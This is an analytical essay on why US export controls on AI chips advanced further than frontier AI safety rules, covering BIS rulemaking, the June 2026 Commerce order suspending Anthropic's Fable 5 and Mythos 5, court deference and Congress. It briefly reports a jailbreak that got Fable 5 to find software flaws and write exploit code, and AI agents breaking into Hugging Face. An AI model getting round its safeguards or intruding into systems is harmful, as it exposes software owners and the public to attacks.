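But Bradford and colleagues also describe what holds the executive branch back. BIS lacks the staff and money for its growing role in national security. Several departments have to agree on each new round of controls, which delays the controls and gives companies time to lobby. The officials who now restrict exports also work in the Commerce Department, which was built to promote trade and spent decades doing so. As a result, BIS may leave a broad power unused for years or use it half-heartedly.

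Requiring a vote in Congress makes a policy harder to adopt, but not impossible when enough members want it. The article contains an example. In July 2022, less than three months before the first chip rule, Congress passed the CHIPS Act, even though disputes over unrelated spending nearly defeated it and members fought to steer money to their districts. The act provided $280 billion, including $39 billion in incentives for chip manufacturing.

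The work by Bradford and her co-authors is also difficult to apply to AI safety because it explains how governments choose among tools for competing with a foreign rival. It does not compare export controls with safety rules for American companies. Part of their explanation also has little to do with legal powers. They describe an American tradition of leaving technology companies alone, in which "the government is only expected to step in to protect national security". If they are right, a safety rule for models could meet strong resistance even when an agency has clear authority to write it.

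### What happened when BIS turned to models

BIS's record is a fairly good test of the argument because the agency has written rules for both chips and models. If legal authority were the main difference, its rules for models should have failed where it lacked that authority.

The government's first attempt at frontier AI rules used the Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute that gives the President powers over industry for national defense. The Act lets the government demand information from companies to study whether American industry can support the military. Biden's executive order of October 2023 told the Commerce Department to use this power on AI developers. On January 26, 2024, the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing or planning the most capable models. The government therefore had the authority it needed,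 at least to gather information, and used it within three months of the order.

In September 2024 BIS proposed turning this single survey into a regular duty. A company would have had to notify BIS every quarter if it was carrying out a training run of more than 10^26 operations or planned to start one within six months (Federal Register 2024). The same duty would have applied to anyone acquiring a very large computing cluster. BIS would then have sent questions, and the company would have had 30 days to answer them.

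The questions would have covered how the company protected its training process, who held the model's weights and what it had found in "red-team" tests, in which testers look for flaws and dangerous abilities. BIS wanted to know, for example, whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, find and exploit software flaws, or copy itself. It estimated that zero to 15 companies were above the thresholds, and that together they would spend about 5,000 hours a year on the reports.

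Because the Defense Production Act concerns military supply, BIS had to present AI safety as a supply problem. It argued that makers of military equipment would build frontier AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and whether an enemy could sabotage them. It added that the defense industry had to prepare for adversaries using such models to develop weapons. This was a reasonable argument for collecting information, but it would have been a much weaker basis for telling a company when it could release a chatbot.

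The proposal set no passing mark for the tests and gave BIS no power to order a developer to fix a model or delay its release. A developer could have complied by reporting alarming results, even if it released the model the next day.

BIS also used a slower procedure than it had for chips. It treated the proposal as a significant regulatory action and took comments until October 11, 2024, before the reporting duty could take effect. The following month, AGORA, a database of AI policy documents, still listed the rule as unfinished in its entry *Establishment of Reporting Requirements for the Development of Advanced Artificial Intelligence Models* (2024). President Trump revoked the order behind the rule in January 2025, and BIS never finalized it.

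The slower procedure probably did not cause the failure. A rule that took effect on publication would have been in force before Biden left office, but it probably would not have lasted. BIS's second rule on models did take effect before he left, and it failed too.

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 included a control on exporting model weights. According to GAO, the office that audits federal agencies for Congress, the rule took effect on January 13, two days before publication. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) created a new entry on its control list for the weights of the most advanced models. It also added a foreign direct product rule for them, a legal device it had used effectively on chips.

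When the Trump administration set the whole rule aside that May, BIS promised a replacement "in the future", according to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *BIS to Rescind Rule on Export Controls for AI Chips*. BIS sent the White House a final rule on the subject on February 26, 2026, but withdrew it about two weeks later, according to Chemical Facility Security News' *BIS Withdraws AI Action Plan Final Rule* (2026). BIS formally repealed the rule that November, removing both the control on weights and the foreign direct product rule attached to it, as Holland & Knight notes.

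The weight control would not have made models safer for Americans, because it restricted where a company could send the weights but did not require any test before the company offered the model to users at home. Its removal is still informative because the same document extended BIS's chip controls to data centers that rent computing power to Chinese companies. BIS made both decisions under ECRA, so a difference in legal authority cannot explain why it widened one control and dropped the other. Officials may have thought the weight control unworkable or bad for American companies, but those would be policy reasons.

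In January 2024, BIS also proposed requiring cloud companies to identify their foreign customers. That proposal is less informative about safety rules because it dealt with who rented computing power, not how developers tested their models.

### Thin authority or missing will?

This record can be interpreted in two ways, and which is right depends on the kind of rule. The government may have had too little authority over models, since it could ask questions and restrict exports but could not set standards. Or it may have had useful authority but lacked the will to use it.

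Existing law gave the government little authority to impose a safety standard, such as a requirement that models pass certain tests before release. The Defense Production Act supported BIS's demand for information, and ECRA applies to exports. A president who wanted to block the domestic release of a dangerous model would have needed a new law or a very bold interpretation of an old one. The Commerce Department's directive against two Anthropic models in June 2026 showed that officials could use export law to put heavy pressure on a developer, but such pressure works less well than a standard that companies can read in advance.

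The reporting duty stalled for lack of political will. BIS had already carried out a mandatory survey, and only a handful of large companies would have had to report. The Defense Production Act stayed the same when Trump took office, but the people in charge of using it had a different attitude. Axios reports that Republicans and industry had regarded Biden's use of the act as an overreach, and that Trump had not invoked it by the summer of 2026. By then his administration wanted to examine powerful models before their release. It asked developers to cooperate voluntarily, though it could at least have tried to revive the mandatory survey.

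The chip controls also depended heavily on political will. ECRA became law in August 2018, but BIS did not impose broad controls on AI chips until October 2022. In January 2026 it used the same rulemaking power to make export approval easier for chips such as the H200. The statute made it easy for BIS to act quickly, but it did not determine when BIS would act or whether it would tighten or loosen the controls.

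Still, weak legal authority and weak political will can reinforce each other. An administration that wants to restrict a chip needs to persuade its own departments, and it can have a rule in force within days. To impose a safety standard, it needs majorities in both chambers of Congress or a legal theory that opponents will call an abuse of power. Moderate concern might be enough for the chip rule but not nearly enough for the safety standard. So legal authority probably did make a difference, mainly by reducing the political effort that chip controls needed.

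A new administration can also drop rules made under existing powers almost as easily as its predecessor adopted them, as Trump's did with the reporting requirement and the Diffusion Rule. A reporting duty written into statute would have been harder to remove, because Congress would have had to vote to repeal it.

Congress created this gap in authority. In 2018 it gave the executive branch broad, permanent power over exports and exempted the use of that power from ordinary court review. It has not given any agency similar power over frontier models, despite several years of warnings and a number of bills that would have done so.

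## What happened when export-control law was applied to an AI model?

On the evening of June 12, 2026, the Commerce Department sent Anthropic a letter about exports. Within hours, the company had switched off its two most powerful AI models for all customers worldwide. No statute gave the department authority over AI safety, so the episode is a good test of how far officials can stretch its existing powers.

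### From release to shutdown

Anthropic released the two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on Tuesday, June 9. They are the same underlying model with different safeguards. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse, including smaller AI systems that block requests that look like hacking attempts. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of organizations for defensive security work.

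Researchers at Amazon then found a jailbreak that led Fable 5 to point out flaws in software despite its safeguards. In one case the model also produced code showing how to exploit a flaw, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The Wall Street Journal reported that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, took the matter to the White House. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, would not confirm this to a House committee in July. He said the government's decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on an evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026).

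Officials tried persuasion before they used the law. One official said the administration had asked Anthropic to pause the release and failed, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. The administration also complained that the company had not taken the jailbreak seriously, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). Anthropic disputes how serious the jailbreak was. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), it said that the government had helped test the safeguards for weeks before the launch and had since offered only verbal evidence of a narrow problem.

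Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12. It required the company to get a license before giving either model to "any destination worldwide or to any 'foreign person' wherever located", according to the text in Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Letter to Anthropic Warned of Curbs on Top AI Models* (2026). Bloomberg reported that Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not explain the danger. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says the company had 90 minutes to comply.

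### How a rule about foreigners reached Americans

Lutnick's letter was an "is-informed" letter, a private notice to one company that it now needs a license for a particular export. Kessler told the House committee that such letters do not need formal sign-off from the State, Defense and Energy departments, which review ordinary license applications, and that this one had no interagency review. The Commerce Department could therefore act against Anthropic even faster than BIS did on chips in 2022.

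If a company releases controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States, export law can treat this as a "deemed export" to that person's country. Lutnick's order therefore covered foreign customers living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, but not lawful permanent residents. Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone and kept its other models online.

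Americans lost access because Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, although the order did not forbid Americans to use the models. With a way to sort them, Anthropic could have kept Fable 5 running for every American without fixing the jailbreak. An American criminal could then have used the same technique that the government wanted to keep from foreigners. That would be a strange result for a safety rule, but an export control restricts who may receive a product and can leave the product unchanged.

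### Is using a model an export?

Lutnick cited two legal grounds. One is a section of ECRA that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets BIS require a license when an item might reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave BIS some factual basis for thinking such a risk existed, but the firm finds no precedent for using these grounds against every foreigner in every country.

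It is also doubtful that using a model counts as an export. A customer who types a question into Fable 5 gets an answer, but not the model's weights or source code. In three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014, BIS said that remote access to cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. Mayer Brown notes that the opinions were still on the agency's website. Congress was also considering a Remote Access Security Act that would give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that its sponsors thought BIS lacked that power.

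Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines the part of the order that applied inside the United States. A deemed export requires the "release" of technology or source code, and BIS explained in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release. The department might reply that access does release the technology, because a foreign laboratory can ask a model huge numbers of questions and train its own model on the answers, a process called distillation.

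The essay argues that the possibility of distillation should not turn access to a model into controlled technology, because export rules do not treat ordinary software that way. Engineers can sometimes reconstruct a program's source code from its object code, the version a computer runs, though this is slow and difficult. The rules still exclude object code from deemed exports.

Other lawyers were less skeptical. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), law professor Alan Rozenshtein called the government's authority plausible but the facts murky. He has suggested that a single answer from a model could count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop a controlled item. That theory avoids the argument about access, but Lutnick's letter restricted the models, not particular answers. The government's case looks stronger for Anthropic's foreign employees who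 could handle the weights than for the much larger number of people who could only ask the models questions.

The Next Web (2026) reported that Legion LegalTech, an American company that had built its platform on Fable 5, asked a federal judge in Washington on June 23 to vacate the order. Mayer Brown notes that the company had employees in Canada. According to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), the company argues that the government exceeded its powers under ECRA and makes a separate claim about the free flow of information. The department withdrew the order a week later, which left the judge little to undo, and the case had produced no known ruling by early December.

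Anthropic chose to comply with the letter and negotiate, so the models went offline even though the legal theory was doubtful. It could have ignored the letter and argued about the meaning of "release" afterward, but it would have risked criminal penalties.

### The negotiations and their price

Talks ended without agreement on Monday, June 15, according to The Deep Dive's *Talks Between Trump Administration and Anthropic End Without Resolution*, which cites Wired. Three days later, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions, which Rep. Liccardo's office published (2026). They asked whether other models had the same capability, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem, and what it must do to get the order lifted. They also asked whether the department had followed ECRA's interagency and public-notice process for emerging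 technologies.

On June 26 Lutnick let a list of approved organizations and their foreign staff use Mythos 5 again, and restored access for Anthropic's foreign employees. He reserved the right to change the list "at any time". Fable 5 remained restricted, so Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first. This makes sense for an export control, since officials could vet a short list of recipients but not the whole public.

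Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on June 30, and Anthropic restored Fable 5 worldwide the next day. In his letter, he based the decision partly on the company's promises. Anthropic agreed to look for and report security risks, disclose malicious use of the two models, and work with the government on how it releases current and future models (Baran, 2026, *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*). The department can bring back the license requirement if Anthropic breaks these promises or if circumstances change.

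Anthropic also built a new safeguard that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique in more than 99% of cases but flags more harmless coding requests. The company promised the government earlier access to future models with important national security capabilities, and staff and computing power for joint research.

Whether the original problem justified the export controls is still in dispute. Anthropic says that several less capable models found the same software flaws, and that every model it tested could reproduce the one demonstration of an exploit. If so, the government had denied one company's customers a capability they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran these tests itself and stood to benefit from the result. The two sides had no agreed standard for judging severity, and a person familiar with the dispute told Axios that such a standard might have made the export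 controls unnecessary.

### What the government asked of OpenAI

While Anthropic was negotiating, its main competitor, OpenAI, was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On June 24 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told his staff that the company would release the model first to a small group of partners because the government had asked it to, The Information reported. The administration would approve those customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026). The preview began on June 26 with about 20 approved organizations, a figure given in *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*.

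The government asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT‑5.6, and the company complied. OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) calls this a "request" and says that such a process should not become "the long-term default". There is no public sign of a license requirement or a threatened penalty. Graylin and Rosenwasser write that the administration extended its restrictions on Anthropic to GPT‑5.6, but this is true only of the practical effect, because they do not identify any legal order against OpenAI.

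After more testing by the Commerce Department's AI center, OpenAI announced on July 7 that it would release the model to the public on July 9. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) described this as a green light from the administration. A White House official objected that "no such permission is required or granted", citing the June 2 executive order, which rules out mandatory licensing.

The official was right about the law, but OpenAI had received its request less than two weeks after a competitor's models became unavailable. When a congressman later asked how the government could get the next developer to come forward voluntarily, Kessler made the connection himself, replying that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

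### What the episode does to the explanations

The argument that AI safety rules stalled because the government lacked clear legal authority looks weaker after June 2026. Officials who wanted to stop a release found a statute that might let them do it, and used it without waiting for Congress to settle the doubts. Ten days earlier, Trump had signed an order disclaiming any power to license models. A lack of clear authority can explain why the government has no safety standard, but it did not prevent the government from shutting down a model.

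Officials still had to work within existing authority, and to use export law they had to describe the risk as foreign access to a dangerous capability. The letter set no test for models to pass and gave other developers no way to tell whether they were in breach. Export law would also be poorly suited to a model that harmed people without any foreigner using it. When AI agents broke into Hugging Face a month later, for example, the danger came from the agents' own conduct.

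The administration's poor relations with Anthropic may also have made officials quicker to threaten penalties. In February the Pentagon had labeled the company a supply-chain risk during a dispute over its models' guardrails. But officials delayed OpenAI's release over similar concerns, so those relations can't be the whole explanation. According to the administration, the important difference was that OpenAI agreed to a delay and Anthropic didn't.

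### Was it worth it?

Supporters of the action have a reasonable case. If the safeguards on a model as capable as Mythos had failed, a hostile government might have gained a powerful tool for attacking banks or infrastructure. Even Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose the controls, concede that using export law against that danger could be justifiable. Mayer Brown observes that the department used the tools it had and can write narrower controls later. Anthropic wants the government to be able to block unsafe releases, but through a statutory process that is "transparent, fair, clear, and grounded in technical facts".

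Most of the criticism concerns the lack of such a process. Small Wars Journal's *America's AI Kill Switch Has No Rules* (2026) summarizes Rozenshtein's view that the government has enormous power over frontier AI but no coherent legal framework for when to use it. Gregory Meeks, the senior Democrat on the House Foreign Affairs Committee, complained that the government was making major policy through private letters to individual companies. More than 100 cybersecurity researchers objected that the shutdown was hampering defensive work, Baran reports.

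Critics also argue that foreign customers learned from the order not to depend on American AI. In India, Kohli wrote in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable* (2026) that a model businesses had built their work on had vanished overnight. Graylin and Rosenwasser note that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the day after the order and advertised it as free of borders. A Japanese laboratory promised "frontier capability without the risk of export controls".

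The marketing shows that competitors saw an opportunity, but not how many customers left. Z.ai could not have built its model in a day, and Chinese open models were already gaining users quickly before June. Still, some loss of trust seems very likely. A foreign company that used Fable 5 had done nothing wrong, had no warning, and could not have protected itself by following a published rule. Lutnick reserved the power to reimpose the controls, so this could happen again.

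As of early December 2026, no one had publicly reported a second order of this kind, although these letters are confidential and a less disruptive one might have gone unnoticed. BIS's remote-access rule that November restricted the chips inside foreign data centers but did not restrict access to AI models. That approach lets BIS limit what Chinese companies can do remotely without claiming, as it did against Anthropic, that answering a foreigner's question is an export.

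## Do courts defer more on chip controls than they would on AI safety rules?

Courts would probably defer more on chip controls than on AI safety rules, but neither kind of rule has had a real test in court. Nvidia lost billions of dollars over the H20 without suing the government, and Congress has passed no frontier AI safety statute for anyone to challenge. The best evidence comes from other export controls, national security measures and attempts to regulate business.

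### Why judges defer on national security

Judicial deference means a court accepts the government's judgment instead of substituting its own. Judges are especially willing to defer on national security because the Constitution makes the President and Congress responsible for defense and foreign relations. The government may also have secret evidence, and officials usually know more than judges about what a foreign power might do.

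In *Department of the Navy v. Egan* (1988), a worker had lost his job at a submarine facility because the Navy denied him a security clearance. The Supreme Court held that the board that hears federal employees' appeals could not review the Navy's reasons. The Court reasoned that deciding whether someone might betray secrets requires a prediction, and that people with the relevant expertise should make it unless Congress says otherwise.

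Courts can defer to the government on national security even when there is evidence of other motives. In *Trump v. Hawaii* (2018), challengers to a ban on entry by people from several mostly Muslim-majority countries cited Trump's hostile statements about Muslims. The Supreme Court considered the statements but upheld the ban, five to four, because national security could reasonably explain it. A court that took this approach to chips would be unlikely to strike down the H20 restriction just because Treasury Secretary Bessent had called it a negotiating chip.

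In *TikTok v. Garland* (2025), a case closer to technology policy, the Court unanimously upheld a law banning the video app unless its Chinese owner sold it. The justices assumed that the law restricted speech, but they gave substantial weight to the government's prediction that China could use the app to collect data on Americans. They relied only on the public record, so secret evidence can't explain their deference.

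### The protection in export law

ECRA also exempts BIS from ordinary court review, which makes the agency's decisions harder to challenge. The Chinese textile maker Changji Esquel sued after BIS put it on the Entity List over alleged forced labor, arguing that ECRA did not allow BIS to list a company for human rights abuses. In 2022 the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit, held that Esquel was unlikely to win. Without ordinary review, the company had to show that BIS had violated a clear and specific command in the statute.

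A chipmaker would face the same test, and it could lose even with the better interpretation of ECRA, as long as BIS's interpretation was not plainly forbidden. BIS's advantage comes more from Congress than from judges' respect for security officials. Congress could give an AI safety agency a similar exemption, though it rarely grants one to agencies that regulate domestic business.

### What a safety rule would face

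If an agency used an old law, such as the Defense Production Act, to require developers to pass safety tests before releasing a model, a developer could ask a court to set the rule aside. Two recent lines of cases would help the developer's case.

In *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), the Supreme Court ended the forty-year-old practice of judges accepting an agency's reasonable interpretation of an ambiguous law. Judges must now decide for themselves what the law means. The Court based its ruling on the Administrative Procedure Act, whose provisions on court review don't apply to BIS's work under ECRA. The ruling therefore threatens a domestic regulator much more than it threatens BIS.

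The major questions doctrine is a bigger obstacle. It requires an agency to have clear permission from Congress before making a decision of great economic or political importance. The Court has refused, for example, to read a workplace safety law as authorizing a vaccine mandate for 84 million people, or a power to "waive or modify" loan rules as authorizing the cancellation of $430 billion in student debt. A licensing system for AI models based on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law about military supply, would resemble these cases. The reporting duty that BIS proposed in 2024 would have been legally safer, since it affected few companies and the Act explicitly covers requests for information.

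But neither doctrine would do much to stop a new statute. If Congress clearly told an agency to test frontier models, the agency would have the authorization that the major questions doctrine requires. These cases help explain why officials could not easily create a safety standard from existing law, but not why Congress failed to pass one.

The First Amendment differs because it also limits Congress and the states. Governments can often require a business to disclose plain facts about its product, but they have less freedom to make it express opinions. In *NetChoice v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court covering California, blocked a state requirement that online companies report on how their services might harm children. The reports would have gone only to the state, but the court still objected that companies would have to give opinions on a contested subject.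 In *X Corp. v. Bonta* the same year, it blocked a requirement that social media companies report how they define and handle categories such as hate speech.

A developer could argue that California's SB 53, which requires it to explain how it assesses catastrophic risk, has the same flaw. The state could reply that whether a model helps someone make a pathogen is mostly a factual question, unlike what counts as hate speech. That reply seems fairly strong for test results and incident reports, but weaker for a company's opinion about which risks are acceptable. An exporter of H200s has no comparable objection, because a license requirement for hardware doesn't make the exporter say anything.

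### When judges refused to defer

National security claims sometimes fail in court. In January 2021 the Pentagon listed Xiaomi, a Chinese phone maker, as a company linked to China's military, which would have barred Americans from investing in it. A federal judge in Washington blocked the listing in March. The Pentagon's evidence was largely Xiaomi's investments in 5G and AI and an award that a Chinese ministry had given its founder. The judge doubted that the case involved weighty security interests, and the government dropped the listing in May.

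Xiaomi won because the Administrative Procedure Act let the judge review whether the Pentagon had good reasons for listing it. A company on BIS's Entity List normally can't challenge its listing that way. The Pentagon has defended later listings more successfully. In 2025, another judge on the same court upheld its listings of the drone maker DJI and the car-sensor maker Hesai.

*Bernstein v. Department of Justice* (1999) is a more direct example of a court refusing to defer on export controls. In the 1990s, Daniel Bernstein, a mathematics student at Berkeley, wanted to publish the source code of an encryption program, and the government required an export license. A Ninth Circuit panel ruled for him 2–1. It held that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so the license requirement was an unlawful restraint on speech.

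The Ninth Circuit withdrew the opinion later that year so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, so the ruling isn't settled law, though it is often cited that way. The government relaxed its encryption rules before the rehearing, and a district judge dismissed what was left of the suit in 2003. Another appeals court held in 2000 that the First Amendment protects source code, so challengers can still make the argument. It would be hard to use for chips and not much easier for model weights, because weights, unlike source code, are billions of numbers that people can't learn much from reading.

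The most important recent defeat for a president claiming emergency powers over trade is *Learning Resources, Inc. v. Trump* (2026). Trump had used IEEPA, which lets a president "regulate" imports and exports in an emergency, to impose tariffs on goods from nearly every country. The U.S. Supreme Court ruled 6–3 that the power to regulate imports does not include the power to tax them.

The six justices in the majority disagreed about their reasoning, as Arnold & Porter's *Supreme Court's Tariffs Ruling Answers Some Major Questions, Leaves Others Open* (2026) explains. Chief Justice John Roberts and two colleagues relied on the major questions doctrine. They rejected the government's arguments for an emergency exception and, at least for tariffs, a foreign affairs exception. The other three thought ordinary statutory interpretation was enough. The three dissenters would have recognized a foreign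 affairs exception. So there was no majority for applying the doctrine to foreign affairs, and Roberts expressly left aside "other powers that implicate foreign affairs".

This makes the chip controls fairly secure legally. IEEPA doesn't mention tariffs, but it lets the President "prevent or prohibit" exports, and ECRA directs him to control them. The importers challenging the tariffs could rely on the statute's wording, but a company challenging a chip control would have to argue against it.

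### Two rulings on Anthropic

Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon shows how courts treat a national security claim against an American AI developer. The company had refused to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or for lethal autonomous warfare. In February and March 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated it a supply-chain risk. Hegseth used two statutes, which Lawfare says the government had publicly used only once before. Anthropic had to challenge his use of each in a separate court.

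Anthropic won in California. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), Judge Rita Lin agreed that courts owe the government deference on national security. But the government's whole justification was a four-page memo based mostly on a fear that Anthropic had a secret way into its deployed models, a claim the government had since backed away from. The government had also kept negotiating with the company it called a threat, and had considered using the Defense Production Act to force Anthropic to supply its models. Lin concluded on August 27 that officials had punished Anthropic for its public criticism and denied it a fair process, and that Hegseth had acted arbitrarily and outside the statute.

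Four weeks later the D.C. Circuit ruled for the Pentagon by two votes to one. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* attributes part of the difference between the rulings to the statutes. The law in the California case covers sabotage or subversion by an "adversary", while the law in the Washington case covers the risk that "any person" might "manipulate" a product. The majority held that training a model to refuse certain tasks was manipulation, whatever the company's motive. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the law in the California case.

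The wording doesn't explain everything, because the two courts also disagreed about why the Pentagon had acted. Lin found retaliation for speech, while the D.C. Circuit found a dispute over a contract term. In April the D.C. Circuit had already refused to suspend the designation while it considered the case. It compared a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict, as quoted in the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*.

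Commentators disagree about which court was right. *Deference Should Follow Expertise, Not Pretext* (Tuli, 2026) argues that courts must separate real security judgments from excuses. *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026) accepts that judges should review such decisions but contends that Lin gave too little weight to the Pentagon's need for a reliable supplier. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* reports that the D.C. Circuit's dissenting judge, Karen Henderson, warned that contractors must now accept the Secretary's demands or risk being called security threats.

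Both results could still be overturned as of early December. On October 13, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, and the administration opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse expects a rehearing because the full court has reversed rulings that favored the executive branch in three major cases since 2018 (2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*). In California, the government had appealed an earlier order by Lin to the Ninth Circuit, and Axios expected it to appeal the August ruling too (2026, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*).

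Judges defer to the government not only in cases about chips or foreign companies. They may also defer to a decision about an American AI model if officials can present it as a security judgment and cite a broad enough statute. But the Pentagon was deciding what to buy and what its contractors could use. A rule about what a developer may sell to the public would reach much further, and the D.C. Circuit's ruling is weak evidence of whether that rule would survive.

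### The government's share of chip sales

The legally weakest part of the chip policy is probably the government's share of sales, 15% for the H20 and 25% for the H200.

The Constitution forbids taxes on exports, as the U.S. Supreme Court repeated in the tariff case. The government can charge exporters for a service, but in *United States v. United States Shoe Corp.* (1998) the Court struck down a harbor charge on exports because it depended on the value of the cargo instead of the use of the port. A charge set as a percentage of chip revenue also depends on the value of the goods. The Export Control Reform Act (ECRA) also forbids fees for considering a license application. The administration could argue that the companies agreed to pay, but they did so to get licenses they needed to sell the chips.

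Nvidia told investors in August 2025 that the government had not published any regulation requiring the 15% payment, and warned that such a payment could expose the company to litigation.

The 25% charge has a better legal basis. In January 2026 Trump imposed it as a tariff on certain advanced chips entering the United States, using a trade law that explicitly mentions duties. It applies to chips made in Taiwan because they have to enter the country for laboratory tests that BIS requires before they go to China. But because the tariff exempts chips for American data centers, a challenger could argue that it is an export tax collected on import.

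It is hard to see who would bring that challenge. A plaintiff in federal court needs "standing", which means a concrete injury that the court can remedy. Nvidia and AMD have such an injury because they pay the charge. But they are better off giving up a quarter of the revenue than selling no chips, and they need BIS's goodwill for their next license. Taxpayers and members of Congress who think the charge is illegal usually can't sue on that basis alone. A Chinese customer might claim that it paid a higher price, but it would have to show that Nvidia would otherwise have charged less, and it also depends on BIS's approval. An unlawful charge could therefore last for years.

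### Did fear of lawsuits hold anyone back?

No court has struck down a federal AI safety statute, so courts could have stalled safety rules only if officials or lawmakers held back because they expected to lose in court. There are some signs that they did. BIS described its 2024 reporting proposal in terms of military supply and asked only for information, as a cautious lawyer would have advised. In June 2026 the Commerce Department withdrew its order against Anthropic's Fable 5 a week after a customer sued. But Anthropic had by then made the promises the department wanted, so the lawsuit may not have influenced the withdrawal.

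In December 2025 Trump warned the states more explicitly, ordering the Justice Department to set up a task force to sue them over their AI laws. He also told the Commerce Department to look for state laws that might violate the First Amendment by forcing developers to disclose information. Illinois legislators still passed their audit and incident-reporting bill five months later.

Decision-makers mostly gave policy reasons for stopping safety rules. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because he thought it targeted models by size instead of risk. Trump opposed Biden's reporting requirement and revoked it before any court had ruled on it.

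The pattern of state laws also fits badly with fear of litigation as an explanation. After the Ninth Circuit's two rulings in 2024, a California legislator worried about the courts would have had reason to avoid rules that make companies describe their own risks. Yet SB 53, which imposes such rules, became law in 2025. The bill that failed, SB 1047, would have banned the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and that ban was less exposed to the same objection because it regulated conduct.

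## Why has Congress gone further on chips than on frontier AI?

By December 4, 2026, Congress had enacted neither new chip controls nor a frontier AI safety law, but it was much closer to enacting the chip controls. Congressional leaders had agreed to include three chip bills in the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defense bill, which nearly always passes. The main safety bill, the FRONTIER Act, was still in a House committee, and its two lead sponsors disagreed about how much state law it should override.

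A familiar explanation, that Congress defers to the President on national security, fits the early history of the chip controls fairly well, but not 2025 and 2026. On this view, members leave chips to the President because China is a military rival, but treat AI safety as ordinary business regulation and argue about it for years.

### When the President loosened the controls

Congress delegated its export powers in ECRA in 2018, and from 2022 to 2024 it let BIS use them against Chinese buyers without overturning any of the rules. Members may have been deferring to President Biden, or they may have agreed with him. His rules kept getting tighter, so members worried about China didn't have to oppose him to get the policy they wanted.

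That changed when President Trump allowed sales of the H200 in December 2025. On January 21, 2026, the Republican-led House Foreign Affairs Committee voted 42–2 for the AI OVERWATCH Act, a bill by the committee's chair, Brian Mast, that would give Congress a say over chip exports. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that fifteen other Republicans had cosponsored it. They did so even though David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, had endorsed a post claiming that the bill would handicap the President. Two Republicans voted no. Few members shared the deferential position of a third, Darrell Issa, who voted "present" after warning that "Congress is not a good regulator".

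The committee also began checking how BIS used its discretion. In November, Mast used a power in ECRA to release the chip licensing records, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026). On December 2, four lawmakers questioned Nvidia's top lawyer, Tim Teter, behind closed doors. According to the committee's summary, reported in The Straits Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave US government feedback*, the Commerce Department had shown Nvidia its proposed conditions for H200 sales in early 2026. Nvidia then collected edits from Alibaba and ByteDance, and Teter explained the Chinese companies' position to US officials on a call.

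Republicans would go only so far against Trump. They supported a procedure that might stop future sales, but the committee rejected, along party lines, a Democratic amendment declaring that H200 sales to China, which Trump had just approved, endangered national security. The bill would mainly block China from getting Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, and Trump has said repeatedly that China should not get them. To that extent Congress was writing his stated policy into law. But he had lifted his own ban on the H20 after three months, and a statute would make it much harder for him to lift a ban on Blackwells.

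### The chip bills and the defense bill

Congress had failed to pass a milder measure the year before. The GAIN AI Act, championed by Republican senator Jim Banks, would have required chip companies to serve American customers before selling advanced chips to China. It had supporters in both parties, but negotiators dropped it from the fiscal 2026 NDAA after Nvidia, with White House backing, lobbied against it.

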